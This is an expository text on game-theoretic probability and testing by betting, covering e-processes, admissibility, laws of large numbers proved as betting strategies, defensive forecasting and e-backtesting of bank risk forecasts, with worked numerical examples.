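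Defining p*(y) = q(y)/E*(y) makes the numeraire E* the likelihood ratio q/p*. The inequality above then becomes Σ p*(y)E(y) ≤ 1, so no valid bet against the null has a positive expected profit under P*. Larsson and colleagues call the set of all measures with this property the effective null. It includes the original distributions and their mixtures. P*, the reverse information projection of Q, is the measure in this set with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q, P). The best growth rate equals this smallest divergence. For two tosses, a fair coin has a divergence of 0.288 from either of Forecaster's coins but only 0.032 from their equal mixture.

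A candidate for P* is easy to check. If P* is a mixture of null distributions and q/p* is a valid bet, then q/p* is the numeraire, because Σ q(y)E(y)/[q(y)/p*(y)] is the expected value of E under that mixture. In the coin example, the contract costs 1 under both coins, so it is a valid bet and therefore the numeraire.

The total probability of P* can be less than 1. Suppose that y is symmetric around 0 under the null and always 1 under Q. Skeptic's best bet pays 2 if y is 1 and nothing if y is −1. P* then gives probability ½ to the outcome 1 and none to any other outcome. The missing half belongs to −1, which never occurs under Q. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) notes that a tester can still treat P* as the sole representative of the null and proceed as if the null were simple.

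The numeraire always pays at least as much as universal inference with the same Q. For a mixture, this is because an average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. The gain may be modest. With two coins and equal weights, the average is at least half the maximum, so the numeraire pays at most twice as much. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, universal inference gives about 30 and the numeraire about 60. After 50 heads, both give about 1.8 million.

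Universal inference also has an advantage when Skeptic may stop early, because the numeraire is optimal only for a fixed amount of data. For one toss of the coin, the numeraire is the bet that always pays 1. Suppose he reports this after the first toss, and the two-toss numeraire after the second. If heads has probability ¾ and he continues only after tails, his expected report is

¾ × 1 + ¼ × 1.2 = 1.05.

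The sequence of numeraires is therefore not an e-process. Skeptic can correct it by reporting the smaller resale value of his contract, 0.93, after the first toss.

### Which e-processes are admissible?

For a point null, an e-process is admissible exactly when it is a test martingale. In their earlier paper on admissibility, Ramdas and colleagues find no equally simple rule for nulls that contain many distributions. They prove that, under a technical condition, every admissible e-process is the smallest wealth across a set of martingales, one for each distribution in the null. Also, a process is admissible if it is a test martingale under every distribution in the null.

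The second condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose the data are independent and normal with variance 1, and the null is that their mean is at most 0. The process exp(S − n/2), where S is the sum of n observations, is a martingale only when the mean is exactly 0, and its expected value falls when the mean is negative. It is still admissible, because raising it anywhere would break the bound at mean 0. More generally, a valid e-process is admissible if it is a test martingale under one member of the null that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under any other member.

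The first condition is too weak. Universal inference for the two coins and a Skeptic who reports the smaller resale value of his contract both report the smallest wealth across two martingales. Over two tosses, however, the contract never does worse than universal inference, and it does better after the first toss and after two matching results. Ramdas and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the null contains two distributions that differ only in a variable Skeptic ignores. He bets on high values in one game and on low values in the other. Although each strategy is admissible in its own game, his smallest wealth can never exceed 1, so he would have done better not to bet.

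### Stochastic dominance

A single account is enough for some problems with large nulls. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a new option Y has any advantage over an existing option X, for example a new drug over an old one. The null is that X stochastically dominates Y, meaning that for every threshold z, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed z. This is a stronger condition than X having the higher mean.

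Skeptic observes pairs of outcomes and bets at even odds on a threshold. He wins if Y exceeds z and X doesn't, loses if X exceeds z and Y doesn't, and otherwise gets his stake back. Under the null he is at least as likely to lose as to win. If the true probabilities of winning and losing are w and l, with w larger, the growth-optimal stake is a fraction

(w − l)/(w + l)

of his wealth. With w = 0.3 and l = 0.1 he stakes half, so his money is multiplied by 1.5, 0.5 or 1. The reverse information projection replaces both probabilities by their average, 0.2, and the likelihood ratios 0.3/0.2 and 0.1/0.2 give the same payoffs.

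Since Skeptic doesn't know w, l or the best threshold, he estimates the stakes from earlier pairs and divides his money among many thresholds. Arnold and colleagues prove that if he keeps enough money on thresholds where dominance fails, his wealth grows exponentially and he is certain to reject eventually.

This wealth is a test supermartingale, although test supermartingales were useless for testing exchangeability. A single toss of an unknown coin can have any probability of heads, so switching coins between tosses can imitate every alternative to exchangeability. Stochastic dominance restricts each pair separately, so switching between distributions that satisfy it always produces another that satisfies it.

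In simulations, three standard tests of dominance rejected true nulls too often when Arnold and colleagues checked them continuously, while the betting test kept false rejections within its 5% limit. When dominance failed, the betting test rejected about as early on average as the best of the three. The choice of stake mattered a lot, and a Skeptic who always staked 10% did worst in every scenario of their main simulation. Rejection shows only that Y is more likely than X to exceed some threshold. Y may be less likely than X to exceed others, so showing that Y dominates X requires a different test.

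## Laws of probability as betting strategies

The law of large numbers says that the frequency of heads settles down to the probability of heads. In the game, it becomes the claim that Skeptic can bet, without ever risking bankruptcy, so that he becomes infinitely rich if the frequency doesn't settle down to that probability. To prove the law, we only have to write down his strategy.

### Upper and lower probability

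Suppose Forecaster buys and sells, at a price of 0.5, a contract that pays y, an outcome between 0 and 1, and a customer asks Skeptic for a contract that pays y². Forecaster has set no price for y², but Skeptic can deliver it if he starts with 0.5, because he can buy y, which is never less than y². He can't guarantee delivery with less, since y² equals y when y is 0 or 1.

The upper expectation of a payoff is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can guarantee at least that payoff. The lower expectation is the most he can pay for the payoff without risking a loss. For y² it is 0.25. If Skeptic pays 0.25 for y² and sells y at 0.5, his net gain is

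y² − 0.25 − (y − 0.5) = (y − 0.5)²,

which is never negative. If y turns out to be 0.5, he only breaks even, so he can't safely pay more. The lower expectation can't exceed the upper one unless Forecaster's prices allow a sure profit.

The upper probability of an event is the upper expectation of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The event's lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that it does not happen.

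Now suppose Forecaster prices two successive outcomes, y₁ and y₂, at 0.5 each. Skeptic can start with 0.5 and spend all his money on the outcome in each round. Each round multiplies his money by the outcome divided by 0.5, so he ends with 2y₁y₂. If the outcomes add up to at least 1.5 and neither exceeds 1, their product is at least 0.5, so he ends with at least 1.

Skeptic needs the full 0.5 because Reality can announce 0.5 in the first round, which leaves his capital unchanged. The event then requires y₂ = 1. If Skeptic has less than 0.5, any stake large enough to bring him to 1 would take his capital below 0 if y₂ were 0. The upper probability is therefore exactly 0.5. The lower probability is 0, because Reality can announce 0.5 twice, so that no bet wins anything and the event fails. If Reality had to choose 0 or 1 each time, the event would require two 1s, and its upper and lower probabilities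 would both be 1/4.

When play never ends, Skeptic's final capital is the limit of his capital. An event happens almost surely if its lower probability is 1, so that the upper probability of its failure is 0. Skeptic can then turn any starting sum, however small, into at least 1 if the event fails. Vovk's (2008) *Game-theoretic probability in continuous time* combines such strategies into one. Skeptic divides his capital into infinitely many accounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the event fails, each account grows to at least 1, so he becomes infinitely rich. In game-theoretic terms, an event therefore happens almost surely when Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes him infinitely rich if the event fails.

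### A law for 1,000 rounds

A finite version of the law of large numbers explains Shafer's example of the 1,000 forecasts of heads or tails, where Skeptic finishes with at least 10 unless the frequency of heads is within 0.1 of the average forecast. Let xₙ be the forecast error in round n, which is the outcome minus the forecast, and let Sₙ be the sum of the errors so far. Skeptic starts with 1 and buys 2Sₙ₋₁/1,000 tickets in round n. Since Sₙ² = Sₙ₋₁² + 2Sₙ₋₁xₙ + xₙ², his wealth is

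Kₙ = 1 + (Sₙ² − x₁² − … − xₙ²)/1,000.

Each squared error is at most 1, so Skeptic can't go bankrupt in 1,000 rounds, and at the end he has at least S²/1,000. If the average error is 0.1 or more in either direction, S² is at least 10,000 and he has at least 10. The upper probability of such an error is therefore at most 1/10.

Skeptic can get a much smaller bound by splitting his money between two of the exponential bets behind Hoeffding's interval, one for each direction. The same error then multiplies his money by about 240 million. But no strategy can reduce the upper probability to zero, because a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row even when the forecasts are perfect.

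### The strong law of large numbers

An almost sure result requires infinitely many rounds. Suppose that in each round Skeptic can buy or sell an outcome xₙ, which can be any number between −1 and 1, at price zero. The strong law says that the average of the outcomes converges to zero almost surely. Shafer and Vovk (2001) prove this in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, using a strategy that bets a fixed fraction of current wealth.

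Choose a fraction ε of at most 1/2. In each round Skeptic buys εKₙ₋₁ contracts, so he can lose at most the fraction ε of his money. His wealth is

Kₙ = (1 + εx₁)(1 + εx₂) … (1 + εxₙ).

To bound it from below, we use the inequality log(1 + t) ≥ t − t² for t between −1/2 and 1/2. The two sides are equal at t = 0, and their difference has slope t(1 + 2t)/(1 + t), which is negative just below zero and positive above it, so the difference is never negative. Setting t = εxᵢ and adding up the rounds gives

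log Kₙ ≥ εSₙ − ε²(x₁² + … + xₙ²) ≥ εSₙ − ε²n.

If the average Sₙ/n exceeds 2ε, the right-hand side is more than 2ε²n − ε²n = ε²n, so Skeptic's wealth is more than exp(ε²n). If this happens for infinitely many n, his wealth is unbounded.

Skeptic doesn't know how far the average will stray or in which direction, so he puts half his money into accounts with ε = 1/2, a quarter into accounts with ε = 1/4, an eighth into accounts with ε = 1/8 and so on. Within each amount, half goes to an account that buys and half to one that sells. If the average doesn't converge to zero, then for some ε it is above 2ε or below −2ε infinitely often, and the matching account grows without limit. The other accounts can't offset this growth, because none of them can go below zero.

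Skeptic's total could still swing up and down forever. To prevent this, he again divides his starting money into portions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... and runs the whole strategy with each. He stops the first portion when it has doubled, the second when it has quadrupled, and so on. Each stopped portion keeps a value of at least 1, so his wealth tends to infinity as more portions stop.

The strategy is explicit enough to run on a computer. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as −1, the accounts together hold about 20 million after 1,000 coin tosses with 600 heads. With 51% heads, however, Skeptic needs more than 20,000 tosses to get his money back.

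The proof uses no probability distribution over sequences. For every sequence, either the average converges to zero or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. Forecaster has to price only xₙ itself, and Skeptic doesn't need a price for xₙ² or for the event that xₙ is positive.

The same proof works if Forecaster announces a new price mₙ in each round, as long as prices and outcomes stay within fixed limits. The average of xₙ − mₙ then converges to zero almost surely. If Skeptic can only buy, he can profit from prices that are too low but not from prices that are too high, so it follows only that the average almost surely exceeds any given positive number at most finitely many times.

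Shafer and Vovk apply the law to a betting market on US presidential elections. Either the average price of a contract on the Democrat approaches the frequency of Democratic wins, or a trader can become infinitely rich without risking more than a dollar. They acknowledge that this assumes elections go on forever and trading costs nothing. The time needed is also unrealistic. If the price were always 0.5 and Democrats won 60% of the time, the strategy above would need about 250 elections, or 1,000 years, to multiply a trader's money by 20.

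Ville's own proof started from the uniform mixture, in which Skeptic spreads his money evenly over all possible probabilities of heads. In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), a translation of a 1955 document, he notes that if Skeptic's wealth stays bounded under this strategy, the gap between the frequency of heads and the forecast probability must shrink at least as fast as √(log n/n).

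### Von Mises's collectives and Ville's objection

Ville developed his martingales in response to Richard von Mises, who proposed in 1919 that probability theory should study individual random sequences, which he called collectives, much as geometry studies lines and planes. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, state his two axioms for sequences of 0s and 1s. The frequency of 1s must converge to a limit, and the limit must be the same in every infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule. Whether a selection rule includes a term depends only on the terms before it.

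The second axiom excludes sequences such as 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., where the frequency of 1s is a half but selecting every second term gives only 0s or only 1s. Von Mises regarded the axiom as a ban on gambling systems, because nobody should be able to improve their odds by choosing when to bet.

If every mathematical function counts as a selection rule, no collective exists except in the trivial cases where the limiting frequency is 0 or 1, because for any other sequence some function selects only the 1s. Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1930s by allowing only a countable list of rules, since collectives exist for every such list. He argued that any logical system can formulate only countably many rules.

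Wald's construction is simple for a finite list. At each step, see which of the rules select the next term. The first time a particular combination of rules does so, write 1. The next time the same combination occurs, write 0, then 1 again, and so on. Suppose there are two rules, one that selects every term and one that selects the terms that follow a 1. The recipe gives

1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

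Half of the terms are 1s, and so are half of those that follow a 1. But the 0s never outnumber the 1s, because each 0 comes after a matching 1. However many rules are on the list, the frequency of 1s approaches a half from one side only. With a fair coin, the 0s would almost surely outnumber the 1s at some point.

Ville proved that every countable list of rules has this defect. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2018) explains why one can't simply add the rules to Wald's recipe one at a time. A rule might select terms so rarely that it appears in a new combination every time, and then all the terms it selects would be the same. The paper's construction ignores the later rules on the list until the earlier ones have appeared often enough. It can also make the gap between the two counts grow more slowly than any chosen positive power of n, whereas for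 a fair coin the gap is typically of order √n.

A martingale can catch such a sequence because the lead of the 1s over the 0s is never negative. Suppose first that the lead keeps returning to some lowest level. The term after each return must be a 1, so a gambler who stakes everything on a 1 at those moments doubles his money each time. A selection rule that chooses exactly those terms also catches the sequence. If we add the rule for a lead of zero to the list above, Wald's recipe produces a new sequence in which the lead never returns to zero, so the rule selects only the first term.

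The lead could also grow without limit, but so slowly that the frequency still converges to a half. A gambler who bets one dollar on 1 in every round then wins an unlimited amount, although his average gain per bet goes to zero. Von Mises's axioms concern only this average, while Ville's criterion uses the total. Skeptic doesn't need to know which side will lead, which level matters or when the pattern begins, because he can divide his money among all the possibilities. Ville proved more generally that for any event of probability zero, a single nonnegative martingale becomes infinite whenever the event happens.

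Few people appreciated this at the time. At a conference in Geneva in 1937, Maurice Fréchet presented Ville's result as part of a broad attack on collectives. Wald protested that critics had first complained that the theory excluded some sequences and were now complaining that it didn't exclude enough. He also doubted that every long-run property was as important as the convergence of frequencies. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his axioms, and admitted that he didn't understand Ville's alternative. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, Paul Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition of a martingale either.

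*A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends von Mises's theory by arguing that it is a physical theory rather than a strictly mathematical one. This reasonably answers the complaint that no real experiment has an infinite limit, but it doesn't answer Ville's objection, which has a finite counterpart that a physicist could check. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that tails never get ahead of heads is about 2.5%, and in a million tosses it is about 0.08%. The frequency of heads can still be close to a half when this happens, so a theory based only on frequencies would miss the anomaly.

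### What the sharper laws need

The price of x alone is enough for the strong law, but it doesn't determine how much the outcomes vary. For example, when N is large, the sum of N fair coin tosses with outcomes 1 and −1 has a probability of about 16% of being at least √N. If Forecaster prices only x and Reality can choose any outcome between −1 and 1, this event has a lower probability of 0, since Reality can always announce zero. Its upper probability is about 32%, because Reality can imitate a fair coin until the sum reaches √N and then announce zeros to keep it there, which doubles the fair coin's probability.

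The central limit theorem needs a second price. Suppose Forecaster sells and buys x at zero and x² at v, and the outcomes have fixed limits. For any smooth, bounded function g, the upper and lower expectations of

g(S_N/√(Nv))

both approach the expected value of g(Z) as N grows, where Z is a standard normal variable.

Skeptic achieves this by tracking a target. Rescale the outcomes so that their total variance over the N rounds is 1, and let v now stand for the rescaled variance of one round. Let U(s, r) be the expected value of g(s + √r Z), where s is the current sum and r is the variance still to come. After an outcome x, the sum rises by x and the remaining variance falls by v. The target changes by approximately

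U′x + ½U″(x² − v),

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to s. (The variance term has this form because, for a normal variable, the derivative of U with respect to r is ½U″.) Skeptic can buy exactly this payoff at no cost, using U′ contracts on x and ½U″ contracts on x². If he starts with U(0, 1), he therefore finishes with approximately g of the final sum. The error in each round is of order N^(−3/2), so over N rounds it shrinks like 1/√N. For a coin with outcomes 1 and −1, x² is always 1, so Skeptic needs only the price of x.

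The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the sum strays over an infinite game. Let Aₙ be the total of the variances that Forecaster has announced. If Aₙ grows without limit and no outcome is too large compared with √Aₙ, then almost surely the largest values of Sₙ keep coming close to

√(2Aₙ log log Aₙ)

and eventually never exceed it by more than any fixed percentage. For a fair coin, this is about 2,290 after a million tosses. The same holds in the negative direction, so the sum must keep changing sign, which rules out Ville's one-sided sequences.

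If the outcomes lie between −1 and 1, Skeptic needs only the price of x to force the upper limit, with n in place of Aₙ. To force the sum to come close to the limit, he also needs a price for x² or some other guarantee that the outcomes vary. *The law of the iterated logarithm in game-theoretic probability with quadratic and stronger hedges* (2012) constructs a strategy for this harder part. Skeptic first uses a little of his money to keep the sum from falling too low, then bets in stages that the sum will not stay too far below the upper limit.

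### Continuous time

In continuous time, Reality chooses a whole path, such as the price of a share at every moment, and Skeptic decides when to trade. Vovk shows that even if the path is continuous and Skeptic can trade only the share itself, the path must almost surely look irregular. For example, a share that reaches 100 can't then rise to 101 without first touching 100 again. If Skeptic buys it at 100 and sells at either 99.99 or 101, he risks a cent to gain a dollar, so the upper probability of such a rise is at most 1/101. He can make the potential loss as small as he likes, so the upper probability is zero. The same idea shows that the path can't rise steadily over any interval. Skeptic can become as rich as he likes as soon as one of these violations occurs, whereas a failure of the strong law makes him infinitely rich only in the limit.

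The path may also stay constant forever, so the price of the share alone doesn't determine a full probability law. Letting Skeptic also trade the square of the path minus elapsed time amounts to setting a price for the path's variance. With both prices, and a path that starts at zero, the upper and lower probabilities of every event in the usual measurable class coincide and equal its probability under Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. The normal distribution follows from the two prices by a continuous version of the strategy for the central limit theorem, rather than being assumed.

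Skeptic needs only one price to bet on a count of events. Suppose calls arrive one at a time, and he can buy or sell the number of calls in any period at a price of 2 per hour. He wants to have 1 at the end of an hour if no call arrives. He starts with e⁻², or about 0.135, and at every moment sells as many calls as he has units of money. While no call arrives, his money grows at a rate of 200% per hour and reaches 1 at the end. If a call arrives, he loses everything. The opposite trades show that the lower probability of no calls is also e⁻², as under a Poisson distribution with mean 2. Vovk proves that the whole Poisson distribution follows from this price. Skeptic needs no separate price for the variance because each call raises the count by exactly 1.

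In *Allowing for Imprecision in the Game-theoretic Characterisation of the Poisson Process*, Erreygers (2026) lets Forecaster give only bounds on the rate. If the bounds are 2 and 3 calls per hour, Skeptic can buy the count at 3 per hour and sell it at 2. The expected number of calls in an hour then lies between 2 and 3, and the expected wait for the next call between 20 and 30 minutes. The probability of no calls in an hour lies between e⁻³ and e⁻², or about 5% and 13.5%.

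These bounds are the same as for an ordinary Poisson process with an unknown constant rate between 2 and 3, but other bounds are wider. For example, the probability of exactly one call in an hour is at most 27% if the rate is constant. Erreygers's formula gives an upper probability of about 30%, because it lets the rate change and uses the rate less favourable to Skeptic at every moment. The worst case for Skeptic is a rate of 2 for the first 36 minutes, which then rises to 3 if no call has come and returns to 2 as soon as one does.

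## How Forecaster can defend himself, and how real forecasts are tested

The betting strategies behind the laws of probability work whatever Forecaster does, but they do not guarantee Skeptic a profit. If Forecaster knows Skeptic's strategy in advance, he can often choose forecasts that prevent it from ever making money, even if he knows nothing about how the outcomes arise.

### Defeating a Skeptic who moves first

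In the binary game, Skeptic hears the forecast p before he chooses his stake. In *defensive forecasting*, Skeptic moves first, announcing a continuous function S(p) that gives his stake for every possible forecast p. Forecaster then picks p, Reality announces y, and Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p).

Forecaster can make sure that this gain is never positive:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, he announces that p, and Skeptic bets nothing.
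- If S is positive throughout, he announces p = 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for tickets that can't pay more than 1.
- If S is negative throughout, he announces p = 0. Skeptic then gives away tickets that may cost him money.

These are the only cases, because a continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere in between. So Skeptic's capital never rises, even if he changes his function every round and Reality helps him.

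For example, suppose Skeptic thinks the chance of rain is 60%, so he will buy tickets below that price and sell them above it. Skeptic reveals what he knows when he reveals his stakes, so Forecaster can defend himself by announcing 60%.

### Calibrated forecasts without a model

The value of the defence depends on which Skeptic Forecaster defeats. Take the Skeptic from the strong law of large numbers, who buys if the forecasts have been too low on average and sells if they have been too high. In the limit of very small bets, Forecaster defends himself by announcing 1 when the total of the past errors y − p is positive and 0 when it is negative. If he also announces 1 when the total is zero, then from the second day on he predicts with certainty that today's weather will match yesterday's. The total error never exceeds 1 in size, so the average forecast matches the frequency of rain almost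 perfectly, but nobody would want these forecasts.

A better requirement is calibration: it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast near 0.7, and similarly for every other forecast. To enforce this, we need a Skeptic who would profit from miscalibration. Let him keep separate records for the levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and divide each forecast between the two nearest levels. A forecast of 0.73 counts with weight 0.7 towards the level 0.7 and with weight 0.3 towards the level 0.8. Write wⱼ(p) for the weight of forecast p at level j, and Tⱼ for the running total of the weighted errors there. Skeptic announces

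S(p) = Σ wⱼ(p)Tⱼ.

Skeptic buys where similar forecasts have been too low and sells where they have been too high. The function is continuous because the weights change continuously with p.

After a round with error e = y − p, the sum of the squared totals Tⱼ² changes by

2S(p)e + e² Σ wⱼ(p)².

The first term is twice Skeptic's gain, which Forecaster keeps at or below zero. The second is at most 1, because the weights add up to 1 and the error is at most 1 in size. After n rounds the squared totals therefore add up to at most n, so no total exceeds √n in size. If forecasts near 0.7 have a total weight of 1,000 among 10,000 forecasts, their weighted average error is at most 100/1,000, or 0.1. If both the weight and the number of forecasts are a hundred times larger, it is at most 0.01. These bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes and require no model of the weather.

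The K29 algorithm in *Defensive forecasting* replaces these levels with a large number of narrow, bell-shaped weights. This leads to

S(p) = Σ exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over past rounds and σ sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. On 1,000 random bits, K29's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. When 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones followed, K29 adapted fairly quickly to each change, although it paused near 0.5 on the way back up. Laplace's rule adapts slowly because it gives all past outcomes equal weight.

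Calibration doesn't require much skill. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. Skeptic can demand more by letting his weights also depend on other information, such as air pressure. Forecaster then has to be calibrated on high-pressure days and on low-pressure days separately.

### When Skeptic's stake can jump

The defence fails if S can change sign without equalling zero. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, consider a Skeptic who bets on 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and on 0 otherwise, staking just enough to double his money if he wins. If Reality always announces the outcome Skeptic bet on, his capital doubles in every round, and he never risks more than he has.

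The same Reality makes calibration impossible if we sort the forecasts into those below 0.5 and the rest, because it rains after every forecast in the first group and after none in the second. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no forecasting method can be calibrated for every sequence, and Dawid gave this simpler example.

If Skeptic instead moves smoothly from buying at 0.499 to selling at 0.501, Forecaster can announce the point in between where the stake is zero. This Reality drives the forecasts towards 0.5 when the calibration test uses ever narrower weights. Rounded to three decimal places, the forecasts eventually all equal 0.500, and it rains after about half of them.

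Forecaster can also defend himself against jumps by choosing his forecast at random, provided Reality can't react to the draw. Suppose he tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The Skeptic who used to double his money now has an expected gain of only about 2% per round, whichever outcome Reality picks. With 0.499 and 0.501, the expected gain is about 0.2%.

Vovk and Shafer extend this to any bounded stake function. If Forecaster knew that Reality would announce 1 with probability q, he could announce q, and Skeptic's expected gain would be S(q)(q − q) = 0. So Forecaster has a good reply to every random choice by Reality. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, he has one way of choosing his forecast at random that keeps Skeptic's expected gain close to zero, whichever outcome Reality announces. The theorem requires a finite list of possible forecasts, and more closely spaced forecasts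 make the gain smaller.

Skeptic can still be lucky, so Vovk and Shafer add bets against the random number generator. They prove that Skeptic's capital is never more than 1 + ε times the capital from those bets, where ε is as small as Forecaster likes. If Skeptic gets rich, we can therefore attribute the gains to the random numbers.

*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that the list of possible forecasts has to keep getting finer. If the possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, Reality can make the average error, counting only forecasts on one side of 0.5, return again and again to at least Δ/4. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster had already shown that random rounding can keep errors of this kind within Δ. For forecasts in whole percentages, the unavoidable error is therefore between 0.0025 and 0.01, which is too small to matter to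 a weather service.

Vovk and Shafer defend the continuity requirement by noting that only continuous functions are computable. Reading more and more of a number's digits doesn't always settle whether it is below 0.5. This is a good argument when forecasts have unlimited precision, but real forecasters round their numbers, so we can always tell whether a forecast is below 50%.

### What a passed test means

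A defensive Forecaster passes Skeptic's test because he knows what the test is. Leonid Levin proved a very general version of this in 1976, and Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* takes it as the starting point for defensive forecasting. Suppose that for every possible distribution, a tester specifies in advance a bet against it that costs at most 1. Under mild mathematical conditions, there is a distribution for which the tester's bet pays at most 1 whatever happens. Levin's distribution isn't computable in general, but defensive forecasts are computable if Skeptic's strategy is.

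Surviving one Skeptic therefore shows that Forecaster can resist that Skeptic's strategy, not that he knows a true distribution. Forecaster can resist many strategies at once by defeating a mixture of them, but his protection against each is weaker. If a strategy starts with 1% of Skeptic's money and Skeptic's total never rises above its starting value, that strategy may still have multiplied its money by up to 100. A strategy outside the mixture, or one that uses better information, can win any amount.

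Vovk and Shafer conclude that the claim that some completely unknown distribution governs a sequence has very little content, since Forecaster can make almost any sequence look random. The claim has more content if someone fully specifies the distribution in advance, because the outcomes can then refute it. They also suggest that we might call defensive forecasts descriptions of the past rather than predictions. This seems a little harsh, because a good description of the past is a useful prediction whenever the pattern continues.

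### Which of two forecasters is better?

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) constructs bets against the calibration of a single forecaster and applies them to weather forecasts. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, so comparing two forecasters is often more useful.

The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)², and lower is better. If the true probability of rain is π, the expected score exceeds its minimum by (p − π)², so the forecast closer to π is better. If one forecaster announces 0.2 and another 0.6, the first is at least as good when π is at most 0.4, the midpoint. To test the claim that the first is at least as good, Skeptic buys rain tickets at a price of 0.4. If he bets as though the chance of rain were 50%, his capital is multiplied by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 if it rains and by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 if it doesn't.

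*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) derives this bet and its counterparts for other scores. With the logarithmic score, the price in the example would be about 0.39. If the claim is that the first forecaster is at least as good under every reasonable score, the price falls to 0.2.

Henzi and Ziegel used these bets on rain forecasts for four airports from 2007 to 2017. The raw forecasts came from a European weather centre that runs its model about 50 times with slightly different starting conditions. They turned these runs into probabilities with two statistical methods. One was isotonic distributional regression (IDR), a general-purpose method, and the other was a simplified version of a method designed for rainfall. They fitted both methods on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The table shows the results for forecasts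 one day ahead, with Skeptic betting against the claim that the rainfall method is at least as good as IDR.

| Airport | Brier score, IDR | Brier score, rainfall method | Skeptic's final wealth | p-value of a standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 0.107 | 0.118 | 5 billion | 0.00001 |
| Frankfurt | 0.109 | 0.114 | 160 billion | 0.02 |
| London | 0.135 | 0.139 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Zurich | 0.104 | 0.110 | 30,000 | 0.006 |

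For forecasts several days ahead, Skeptic has to place new bets before the old ones have paid out. With a five-day forecast, Henzi and Ziegel give him five accounts, each of which bets every fifth day, and average the results. This test is valid but much less powerful. At five days, the full version of the rainfall method beat IDR in Brussels with a p-value of 0.0002, but Skeptic finished with a capital of only 17.

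For Frankfurt, Skeptic's wealth is 160 billion, but the standard test gives a p-value of only 0.02. The results differ so much because the two tests have different null hypotheses. Skeptic bets against the claim that the rainfall method is at least as good on every single day, whereas the standard test concerns the average.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, explain why this matters. Suppose one forecaster is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A Skeptic who bets only on Sundays can get rich by refuting the claim that this forecaster is never better, but it would be misleading to call her the better forecaster. They therefore test the claim that she has been no better on average up to any point. Their e-process is an average, over different values of λ, of

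exp(λD − ψ(λ)V),

where D is the total score difference in her favour so far, V measures how much the daily differences vary, and ψ(λ) is a penalty for larger bets. Her good Sundays can't make this large, because D also includes the other six days. When Choe and Ramdas applied their method to the same airports, they did not find strong evidence that IDR had been better on average in Frankfurt.

Their largest comparison covers all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Las Vegas betting odds, converted to probabilities, had a better average Brier score than the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. The e-value was 2,979, and the 95% confidence sequence for the difference ran from 0.0006 to 0.0027. If the odds had been exactly right, a difference in the middle of this range would mean that FiveThirtyEight was typically off by about 4 percentage points.

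Choe and Ramdas also tested K29, which forecast each team's results from its current season. It trailed the odds by about 0.0115, while a constant forecast of 50% trailed by only 0.0091. K29's calibration guarantee is weak over a season of 162 games, and it doesn't cover the rescaling Choe and Ramdas used to make the forecasts for the two teams in each game add up to 1. Even when the guarantee applies, it doesn't ensure that K29 predicts baseball games well.

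The method assumes nothing about how games or forecasts develop over time, so it shows only that the odds were better in those ten seasons. To conclude that they will be better next year, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past.

### Testing a bank's risk forecasts

Banks have a reason to keep their risk forecasts low, because higher forecasts require them to hold more capital. One measure of risk is the 99% value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Another is the 99% expected shortfall, the average loss on those days. International banking rules now rely on expected shortfall, though at the 97.5% level.

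Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel proposed testing these forecasts with bets, a method they call e-backtesting. Suppose a bank reports a value-at-risk of €10 million and an expected shortfall of €12 million. Skeptic buys a contract that pays the part of the day's loss above €10 million. If the bank is right, the contract pays an average of €2 million on the 1% of days when the loss exceeds €10 million and nothing on other days, so its price is €20,000. A loss of €13 million pays €3 million, or 150 times the price. If the bank has understated its expected shortfall, the contract is worth more than its price, even if the value-at-risk is also wrong.

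Skeptic loses his stake on about 99 days out of 100, so he has to bet small amounts and wait. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) used simulations in *On E-Backtesting* to estimate how many days of data he needs for an 80% chance of reaching a given wealth. The table shows their results.

| Error in the bank's 99% forecasts | Days to reach 3.5 | Days to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal losses, both figures 50% too low | 46 | 84 |
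| Normal losses, both figures 20% too low | 384 | 653 |
| Normal losses, both figures 10% too low | 1,708 | 2,861 |
| Normal losses, correct value-at-risk, gap to expected shortfall 50% too low | 3,670 | Over 6,000 |
| Heavy-tailed losses that the bank treats as normal | 1,218 | 2,114 |
| Heavy-tailed losses, both figures 10% too low | Over 6,000 | Over 6,000 |

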